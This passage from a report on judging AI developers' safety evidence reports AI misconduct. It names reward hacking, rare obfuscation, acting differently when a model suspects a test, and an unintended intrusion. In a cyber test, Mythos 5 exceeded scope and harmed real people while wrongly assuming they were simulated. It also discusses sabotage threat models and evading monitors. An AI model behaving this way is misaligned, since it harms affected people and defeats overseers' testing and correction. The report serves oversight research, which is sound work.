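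Anthropic's search for such cases rested on another false assumption, that it had identified every transcript in which Claude could have had internet access. It first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts that it believed fit this description, and on July 30 it disclosed the three incidents it found. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts that also had access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The search had demonstrated that there were three incidents in the scanned transcripts, but the claim that there were only three overall was an extrapolation, which the fourth incident disproved within weeks.

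The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts described earlier. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, partly because it rediscovered the cases Anthropic already knew about, but it still depends on Claude recognising an incident when it reads one. The incidents contributed to the higher risk rating in Anthropic's August report.

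In a separate case, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test deliberately, not through a configuration error. This was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was dealing with were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

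Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. The case supports them, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well. According to the technology site XenoSpectrum (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up work, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

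### Checks a reviewer can ask for

A reviewer can start with the mix of uses, which the developer should be able to show in a table like the one for payments, with each kind of task's failure rate, share of the tests and share of recent real use. If the developer has no data on real use, the reviewer can try several plausible mixes and check whether the claim holds under the worst of them. The developer should also report what kind each failure was and who classified it. If the records don't include this, the reviewer should assume whichever combination of failures is worst for the claim.

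Reviewers need evidence of how the test environment was actually set up, not just a description of the intended set-up. If a test is safe only when isolated from the internet, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each series of runs and record the result. If a developer reports that it searched its logs and found nothing, the reviewer should ask how it chose the logs and whether the search could find known cases planted in them.

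A developer can measure the effect of evaluation awareness by running the same tasks with and without signs that they are a test. One such experiment, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, covered about 32,000 runs of six models. Labels that marked a prompt as evaluation or deployment predicted changes in how often the models refused, and did so more reliably than whether a model mentioned being tested in its reasoning. No single added clause had a clear effect after statistical correction, so a developer should vary the whole framing of a task rather than one sentence. The author describes the results as correlational. This kind of comparison can also understate the effect, because the model may recognise the supposedly natural version as a test too. A developer with access to the model's internal activity can also reduce the awareness directly, as researchers have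 done with open-weight models.

The most useful check is to compare test findings with monitored pilot use. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports on both. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found rare cases of several kinds of unwanted behaviour, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but no overtly malicious actions or deliberate underperformance. This evidence comes from people doing real work, so it avoids many of the problems of artificial tests. But it includes only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff do not use the model as the public does.

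A rate per completion also can't be compared directly with a rate per task. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can require hundreds. If a task takes 200 completions and the unwanted behaviour is spread evenly among them, a rate of 0.01% per completion means it occurs in about 2% of tasks. A reviewer should convert both results to the same unit before comparing them.

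An agent may misbehave at different rates in the test and the pilot because the tasks differ or because the test environment affects its behaviour. To find out which, the developer can rebuild a sample of the pilot tasks in the test environment and run the same version of the agent on the copies. If the agent misbehaves less often on the copies than it did on the originals, the test environment is probably affecting its behaviour, and the reviewer should base the projection on the pilot.

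## Applying old evidence to a larger or newer model

One version of the agent completed all 3,000 test tasks. Suppose the developer replaces it and reruns only 300 of the tasks on the new version, again without a failure. By the rule of three, those 300 runs support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. To keep claiming 1 in 1,000, the developer has to make a continuity argument, showing that the new version is enough like the old one for the old results to count. AI developers often need this argument because they replace their models every few months, and a new model has no record of public use.

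### The continuity argument in Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, contains such an argument and a list of changes that would undermine it. Anthropic describes the report as practice for future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covers sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged this risk to be very low but not negligible.

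Three claims about Opus 4 support the judgement. The model is unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks it cannot reliably conceal what it is doing. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic tested Opus 4 for all of this, but it also drew on its experience with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

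1. A great many people had used Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's staff had used it to write code on the company's research systems, and researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous aims in it.
2. None of them had seen it make a viable attempt at sabotage.
3. If it had had such aims, somebody would probably have noticed, because it was bad at concealment even in tests designed to draw this out.
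4. Opus 4 differs from Sonnet 3.7 only moderately, and most of its new uses are larger versions of old ones.
5. Opus 4 is therefore unlikely to have such aims either.

Anthropic calls the reassurance partial. It also defends its tests by pointing to Sonnet 3.7. The faults that users found in that model, such as writing code that passes a check without solving the problem, had generally appeared in testing before release. This is some evidence that the tests were reasonably thorough and that the model did not behave differently after release.

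The argument depends heavily on the third step. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the old model has dangerous aims, and assumes that a safe model would never show a warning sign. A clean record lowers that estimate to about 1% if a dangerous model would have shown a warning sign 90% of the time, but only to about 5% if it would have shown one half the time. A clean record is therefore better evidence of safety for a model that is bad at concealment, and continuity arguments get weaker as models get better at it.

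An outside reader also has to take the fourth step partly on trust, because Anthropic gave METR a rough estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7 but removed it from the public version. The steps are also not independent of the tests, because Sonnet 3.7 helped to run and score some of the evaluations of Opus 4. A hidden fault in Sonnet 3.7 could therefore have distorted both its own record and the assessment of Opus 4. Anthropic's main defence is that people spent dozens of hours reviewing the evaluator's work.

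### The changes that would undermine the argument

Anthropic wanted the argument to be usable for later models, so it left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, because a model about to be released would have no such evidence. But it warned that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It therefore listed 13 claims the argument depends on, with examples of what would cast doubt on each. The table gives nine of these claims.

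| Claim the argument depends on | Change that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every new model in wide use | Broad use, even inside the company, of a newly fine-tuned model |
| Anthropic knows of no further dangerous goals | Worrying findings in a new audit |
| The audit would find dangerous goals in a model no more capable than Opus 4 | An experiment in which a deliberately misaligned model passes the whole audit and could still do the harm |
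| The tests detect abilities that could defeat the audit | A new method that more than halves a model's failure rate on a sabotage test |
| The model has no new abilities that put the audit in doubt | A reasoning gain worth at least three months of early-2025 progress, or far more reasoning outside readable text |
| The model is not much weaker than its scale and training would predict | Scores on risky tasks that peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly fall for no clear reason |
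| Many kinds of monitoring show what the model does | A high-risk use that fewer than 25 technical staff can observe |
| People take part in critical safety and security work | A safety function in which models do nearly all the work and no expert checks it closely |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (practice attempts that training rewards), or pretraining gains equal to five times the computing power |

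The other four concern Anthropic's security and heavy reliance on Claude by a major government or a rival AI developer. Such changes can invalidate the argument even if the model stays the same. For example, if a government began to let Claude influence high-stakes decisions, the reasoning about Opus 4 would need to be re-examined.

If a model crosses one of these limits, the old argument no longer covers it without further investigation, though the model is not necessarily dangerous. For a newly fine-tuned model, Anthropic suggests repeating part of the audit. A reasoning gain much larger than three months' worth would call for a full revision and a new approval. Anthropic exempts only small "patches", which use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and are not expected to change the model's alignment.

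The two limits on growth have different baselines. Anthropic measures the gain in reasoning relative to Opus 4, but the fivefold increase in training relative to the last covered model it deployed. If it released three covered models after Opus 4, each with four times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last, the third would have 64 times as many as Opus 4, yet none would exceed the fivefold limit. Of the two limits, only the reasoning limit could stop this series, but the table lists no test for measuring reasoning gains.

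Setting the limit at three months of progress at the early 2025 pace was a good choice, because a limit of "three months of current progress" would have allowed larger changes as development accelerated. If progress later became twice as fast, models would reach the fixed limit in six weeks.

### Why the argument covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5

Anthropic worked through the whole list for Claude Opus 4.1. It ran a lighter audit rather than simply assuming that the new model was safe because the old one was. The audit included simulated scenarios and a test of whether the model could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. It found no major new reason for concern. The model's reasoning worked much like Opus 4's, its general abilities had improved moderately, and it was under the same oversight. For six of the 13 claims, Anthropic wrote only that the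 release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing, which is plausible for claims about things like the security of its servers.

The claim that progress is gradual is harder to check. Anthropic says Opus 4.1 is a moderate improvement on Opus 4, but the public version omits some of the details, so an outsider can follow the reasoning but can't confirm it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside the argument's scope. Sonnet 4.5 had additional abilities, and both models showed more evaluation awareness than Opus 4. Anthropic thought the argument would need at least minor revisions to cover them. A rule based on size alone might have kept Haiku 4.5 in scope, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, even though the audit had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

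Anthropic had released both models before it finished the pilot report on October 26, 2025. The report's evidence ran only to August 20, so when it was published, its argument already failed to cover two models in public use. Anthropic used the list to exclude its own products, which is a point in the list's favour. But the exclusion also shows how quickly such an argument can go out of date.

### From one model to any near-future model

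In February 2026, Anthropic stated the continuity argument more broadly. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that any model trained under its current standard practices in the near future is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals. "Coherent" here means that the model pursues the goal consistently across many kinds of situation. The claim has three supports:

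- No earlier Claude model had shown warning signs of such goals in wide use.
- Anthropic believes its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model directly for seeking power. It asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each kind of training task from 0 to 100 for this danger, and no score was above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of them.
- Researchers who tried to train misaligned models on purpose found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce a coherent or well-hidden dangerous goal.

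In the text below the claim, Anthropic qualifies it, writing that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires experience deploying an earlier model that was trained similarly and was not dramatically less capable. That model must also have shown no significant warning signs while many people were looking for them. A reviewer should therefore take "the near future" to last only while these conditions hold, and should check them again for each new model.

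The list of 13 claims also changed. Anthropic added a limit on one ability, saying that a score above 60% on the test with the harmful side task would clearly be reason for concern. It removed the claim that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Anthropic does not explain the removal, but elsewhere in the document it expects some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6. A change in who was using Claude had apparently made this assumption from the pilot report doubtful within four months.

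In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a larger gap in abilities between Opus 4.6 and the new model than between earlier releases. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to its continuity argument, but still counted it as some evidence. It also became less confident in the experiments with deliberately misaligned models, because researchers had run them on the much weaker Sonnet 4. In February, Anthropic had counted similar experiments as some evidence about Opus 4.6.

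In the section on future models, Anthropic has replaced its list of limits with a statement that it is likely to redo its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change the overall assessment. This lets the company respond to changes it did not foresee, but outsiders can no longer point to a specific limit that has been exceeded.

By August, Anthropic had narrowed its claim. It wrote that experience with its earlier models made severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment unlikely in the models the report covered, and it no longer mentioned models in the near future. The limitation mentioned earlier, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, weakens the fourth step of the continuity argument. If a moderate increase in scale can suddenly change behaviour, similar training is weaker evidence of similar aims.

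### How continuity held up in 2026

The assumption that a new model will resemble the old one seems to have held for Mythos Preview's behaviour but failed for its abilities. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, although earlier versions of Mythos Preview had shown active obfuscation in rare cases. The model was much better at software engineering and hacking, and staff let it work more independently. Anthropic still rated the risk very low, but higher than for any previous model. A developer who had correctly predicted the new model's aims from the old one's would still have underestimated the risk.

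The record of "no warning signs" was also incomplete. The fourth cybersecurity incident described earlier, from January 2026, involved what Anthropic identifies as an early version of Opus 4.6, the subject of the February report. Anthropic had extensive logs but took about seven months to discover this real intrusion by its own model, so a reviewer who had assumed a 90% chance of noticing a warning sign should lower that figure. The incident does not show that the model had a dangerous goal.

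SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its internal "Model 2" a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the model heavily for its own work and had no plans to release it. A continuity argument therefore has to cover internal models too, and outsiders may learn of these only when the company chooses to describe them.

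Observers disagree about whether overall progress was still gradual. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic's August data show its models' abilities growing faster than linearly. Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, which would have crossed one of its warning lines, but METR was less sure.

### The record of capability forecasts

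A developer makes a forecast when it decides in advance how long a safety argument will stay valid. It also makes one when it adds a margin for the improvement it expects from further training, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. Some well-known forecasts of AI progress have been far too slow. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had expected this in 2035, and AI experts had expected it in 2030.

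A safety argument can also become outdated before it is finished. In the pilot report, Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments. The company saw warning signs of this in the evaluation awareness of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 before the outside review was complete.

A few forecasts that proved too low are weak evidence of a lasting bias. A single cause, such as faster progress in training methods, can make many forecasts too low at once, and forecasters may since have overcorrected. But underestimating progress is the worse error, because a developer who does so keeps relying on an argument that no longer applies, while one who overestimates it only reruns some tests earlier than necessary. This is a reason to prefer limits that depend on measured changes, like those in the pilot report, over a fixed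 period based on expected progress.

### How smooth averages hide abrupt changes

Even an accurate forecast of an index may be little help in predicting the one ability that matters for safety. Suppose an index averages 20 abilities. Nineteen of them improve by one percentage point, and the twentieth rises from 10% to 60%. The average goes up by about 3.5 points, which could look like the gain from an ordinary release. If the twentieth ability is breaking into computer networks, the old safety argument may no longer hold.

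An abrupt change can also come from a small, steady improvement. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all go right, mistakes are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |

Between the first row and the third, the model's success rate on each step rises by four percentage points, and it goes from almost always failing the task to succeeding more than a third of the time. Real agents do not fit these assumptions exactly, but Anthropic relied on the same effect in the pilot report when it argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes to carry out a long harmful plan without failing visibly. Because of this effect, small gains in reliability can quickly remove that protection.

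Anthropic's own descriptions show how fast this happened. In the pilot report, Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. By April, Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview in terms of tasks that would take a specialist "hours or days". The first description refers to the model's own working time and the other two to a specialist's, so they aren't on the same scale, but they clearly show improvement.

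Anthropic's August figures give a more direct comparison. They appear in Lü Qian (2026), *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. That gain was smaller than the one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. On CoBench, however, a test of 449 real research and development problems from Anthropic, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

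The CoBench score therefore fell by 4.5 points between the first two models, when the index rose more, and then rose by 12.5 points when the index rose less. If each model tried each problem once, differences of up to about 6.5 points could be due to chance. The fall may therefore mean nothing, but the rise is very unlikely to be chance. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. Model 2 covered more than a third of the remaining distance to that score in one step, which a reviewer who looked only at the index would have seen as a minor update.

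Recent evidence also shows gradual change, and some apparent leaps are not real. In February, Opus 4.6 did very well on AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark, even without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic attributes the result to leaked benchmark questions, not to a large improvement in silent reasoning, which monitors cannot read. On problems that had not leaked, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 performed about the same without written reasoning. Each could solve half of the problems that take a person around 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times.

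Behaviour was fairly stable between those two models as well. Anthropic had greatly increased reinforcement learning, but the rate of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored, did not rise significantly. The exception was that over-eager actions became moderately more common when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. An average over all kinds of work would have hidden that increase.

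A developer should therefore set limits for the specific abilities its argument depends on, as Anthropic did with the 60% limit in February. An overall index can also warn that something has changed, but a small rise in the index does not show that the old evidence still applies. An unchanged score on a test that both models have nearly mastered does not show this either.

### The EU rule on similarly safe models

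The European Union has its own rule for carrying safety evidence from one model to another. It is in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the 2025 text, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

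- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need an evaluation by independent outsiders for that risk. The Commission can update the code, so a developer who wants to use the exemption should check the version in force.

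The EU rule is stricter about abilities than Anthropic's scope. Anthropic allowed a reasoning gain of almost three months' progress, while the EU rule allows practically no gain on the relevant benchmarks. Opus 4.1 fell within Anthropic's scope, but it could have failed the EU rule if any of those benchmarks had shown its moderate improvement. The EU rule suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model much better than an upgrade.

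Benchmarks might not be enough to judge a model like Haiku 4.5, because a small model could score below the reference model on all of them and still be more aware of being tested. The third condition would exclude such a model only if the developer had measured that awareness and recognised that it made the safety tests less trustworthy. Anthropic's list includes a more direct question, whether the audit still works on the new model, and a developer using the EU exemption should ask it too.

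## Claims about abilities that were not tested or that tests no longer measure

Showing that a model lacks an ability can replace much other evidence. If a model cannot break into a bank's network, nobody has to show that it wouldn't try or that a monitor would stop it. But testers only see that a model did not do something. To conclude that it cannot, they have to assume that their test would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

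A claim about an ability that nobody tested has no direct evidence behind it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The threat covers fields from energy and robotics to cyberwarfare, but Anthropic's evidence comes from software and AI research, which it uses as an "early proxy" for the rest. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considers the proxy probably sound but asks for an argument to support it, such as a comparison between AI models and human experts in each field.

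A test can also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. The model may refuse the task, lack a tool it needs or do badly on purpose. Researchers call the work of overcoming such obstacles elicitation. In subjects such as biology, Anthropic tests a variant of the model trained to refuse less often. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes another remedy, an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that it had not underestimated the model's abilities. These answers are only the developer's word, but an outside tester may have no other way to learn how a model was trained and set up.

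A test may also be saturated, meaning that models score near the top and it no longer shows the limit of their abilities. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Failure on a hard test is some evidence of inability, but when a model passes a test that has become easy, we can't tell from the result what it would fail at.

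### The February 2026 claim about automated research

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that this was enough to make the risk very low. It compared the model with an entry-level researcher at the company. The table gives the evidence in its report.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved about 21 on average | The model still fails at some software work |
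| First internal suite of AI research tasks | At or near the top on most tasks | No upper limit on ability |
| Second internal suite of AI research tasks | 0.613, above the "rule-out" score of 0.6 | The suite can no longer exclude entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | Depends on how Anthropic ran the survey |
| Pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence | Weak evidence that research had not sped up |

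The designer of the second suite chose 0.6 by judgement as the score below which a model supposedly could not match an entry-level researcher. A model that scores higher does not necessarily match one, so once Opus 4.6 passed 0.6, the suite could no longer show whether it did. With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic based its argument mainly on the survey.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. A model would meet the threshold if the chance of this was above 50%. Staff said it could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks on its own and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. These comments are arguably better evidence than the count of 16, because the weaknesses they describe could be tested.

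METR, which saw the questions, found several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the other eleven in the same way, so it would have missed anyone who had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

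One of the five never answered directly. In its original review in May, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR removed the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The survey question also specified "modest" improvements in supporting software, but the risk report omits that word and so appears to allow for more improvement than staff had considered.

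METR also doubts that people can judge such questions accurately, partly because of its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly criticizes Anthropic's productivity surveys as "mostly capturing vibes". In February, staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

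METR's most important objection, which applies even if every answer was correct, is that a model could speed up AI progress enormously and bring about the dangers Anthropic describes without fully automating research. For example, it might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people decided only what to study.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Non-public information from Anthropic helped, but METR still needed outside evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Much of this outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its claim. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether a conclusion is true and whether the developer had good grounds for it, because a developer who was right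 on poor grounds may be wrong about the next model.

### What 16 answers can exclude

Suppose the 16 people were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff and all of them said no. The method behind the rule of three, (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, then gives a 95% upper limit of 17% on the share of all staff who disagree. Leaving out the missing answer raises the limit to 18%. To get it below 1%, Anthropic would have needed about 300 answers, all of them no. If the reviewer uses the first answers instead, 5 of the 16 people did not choose "unlikely", which is compatible with a share of anywhere from 11% to 59% among all staff.

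METR counted the small sample as only a minor fault, and the calculation suggests why. It bounds the share of people who hold an opinion but doesn't show how likely the opinion is to be true. Each "unlikely" could mean a 1% chance or a 49% chance. If all 16 people had privately thought 40%, they would all still have answered "unlikely", and so would 16,000 people who thought the same. A 40% chance that a model is about to match an entry-level researcher is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk. METR recommends adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage, using more neutral wording, and asking more people.

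The respondents may also have made the same mistake. Suppose Opus 4.6 did meet the threshold and each person had a 30% chance of realising it. If they judged independently, the chance that all 16 would miss it is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%, so a unanimous no would be strong evidence. But colleagues use the same tools and hear the same opinions, and if all of them had tried the model only on short tasks, they could all have missed what it can do on long ones. At 30% each, about five people would be expected to notice, and five people first gave another answer. The result before the follow-up was therefore about what these assumptions predict for a model that met the threshold. Anthropic's explanation of the five answers may well be right, but then the case depends more on that explanation than on the vote.

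### The same claim from August to November 2026

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research and was arguing mainly about the pace of its work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it believed the research was not twice as fast. A claim about pace partly answers METR's objection because it covers the case in which people still direct the research.

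The evidence had meanwhile weakened. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Even so, Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold, described earlier, concerned the models of July 15 but appeared on November 5, almost four months later.

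On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

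The evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic's August claim is wrong. The interval includes values below and above a doubling, and AI may not account for all of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 60% of the gain, AI alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. But Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A claim that AI has not doubled the pace now needs much better support than it did in February.

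Outsiders cannot check most of that support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it all would probably not have ended the disagreement.

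The narrower claim, that no model can do all the research by itself, has held up better. METR (2026) is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development. It considers the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a tester can check. It bases this mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and on information from Anthropic. METR made these observations on September 23, before it finished the broader study, which it recommends for a fuller picture.

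As public tests saturate, outside reviewers come to depend on the developer for much of their evidence. In the spring, METR could fill the gaps in Anthropic's case with its own evaluations and the public record. By September, its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and on trends from earlier models. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, and METR's own tests only complemented this information.

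This change can be hard to see in a system card. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model remains well below its human engineers at AI research and that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". METR did think Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. But METR's 38 hard tasks had not established an upper limit on the model's abilities, and the card's summary gives little sign of this. When a card cites outside tests as evidence that a model can't do something, the reviewer should find out whether the model failed any of them.

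### OpenAI's decision to delay Astra

OpenAI faced a similar gap in August 2026 but drew a different conclusion. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. After a few days of tests on OpenAI's next model, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that "we cannot rule out" this level.

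OpenAI did not claim that Astra had the ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

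After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded by September 1 that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but a perfect score did not show how large its ability was, and the model might have seen the flaws in training. Within weeks, OpenAI replaced the benchmark with a new test built from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra far outperformed the company's previous model. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

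Because of these precautions, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release. It also did not restart one large training run until August 28, though that run had stopped for security work after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

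Once a developer stops claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it needs evidence that its safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other safeguards would still have to stop the rest, about one request in twelve.

The two companies' decisions are not perfectly comparable, because they concerned different dangers and Opus 4.6 was much further from replacing Anthropic's researchers than Astra was from the Critical level. Both conclusions seem to have been correct. But if OpenAI had been wrong about Astra, it would have caused an unnecessary delay, whereas if Anthropic had been wrong about Opus 4.6, it would have had few special precautions against automated research in place, since its case relied on the model's limits.

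### What to assume when a test is missing

A developer with no useful test for an ability still has to act as if the ability is either present or absent. The developer can assume it is absent, assume it is present, or take the best measurement available and add a safety margin.

| Default | Cost if the model lacks the ability | Cost if the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume absent | None | Users and outsiders face the danger without special safeguards |
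| Assume present | Delay, expensive safeguards and blocked legitimate work | The same costs, plus any harm the safeguards fail to prevent |
| Add a safety margin | The same costs, but only once the model gets close to the limit | Little if the margin is wide enough, otherwise the same as assuming absence |

It is reasonable to assume that a model lacks an ability if it fails at something much easier that the harmful task requires. METR accepts this kind of evidence, noting that simple benchmarks could be enough for a field in which models are very incapable. Otherwise, whether to assume the ability is absent depends on the stakes. If precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth taking when the probability that the model would cause the loss is above C/L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold is one in a thousand. A survey whose most reassuring answer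 is "below 50%" cannot show that the probability is that low.

Assuming that a model has an ability protects people even if testers wrongly believe it doesn't, and developers already do this for some dangers. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having the abilities in its first category of chemical and biological risk, which concerns known weapons. But a developer that did this for every untested ability would needlessly restrict useful models. It would also have less reason to build better tests, since the results would rarely change what it did.

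A safety margin takes less work, but it needs a test that still gives a meaningful score. If a developer thinks a score of 0.6 marks a dangerous ability and that better tools could add 0.1 before the next review, it should begin its precautions at 0.5. The margin can also allow for weak elicitation, if the developer has measured how much scores rise when a skilled team spends longer on the same model. A margin doesn't help when the test is saturated, because a model at the top of the scale could be just above the limit or far beyond it. The developer then has to build a harder test or assume that the ability is present.

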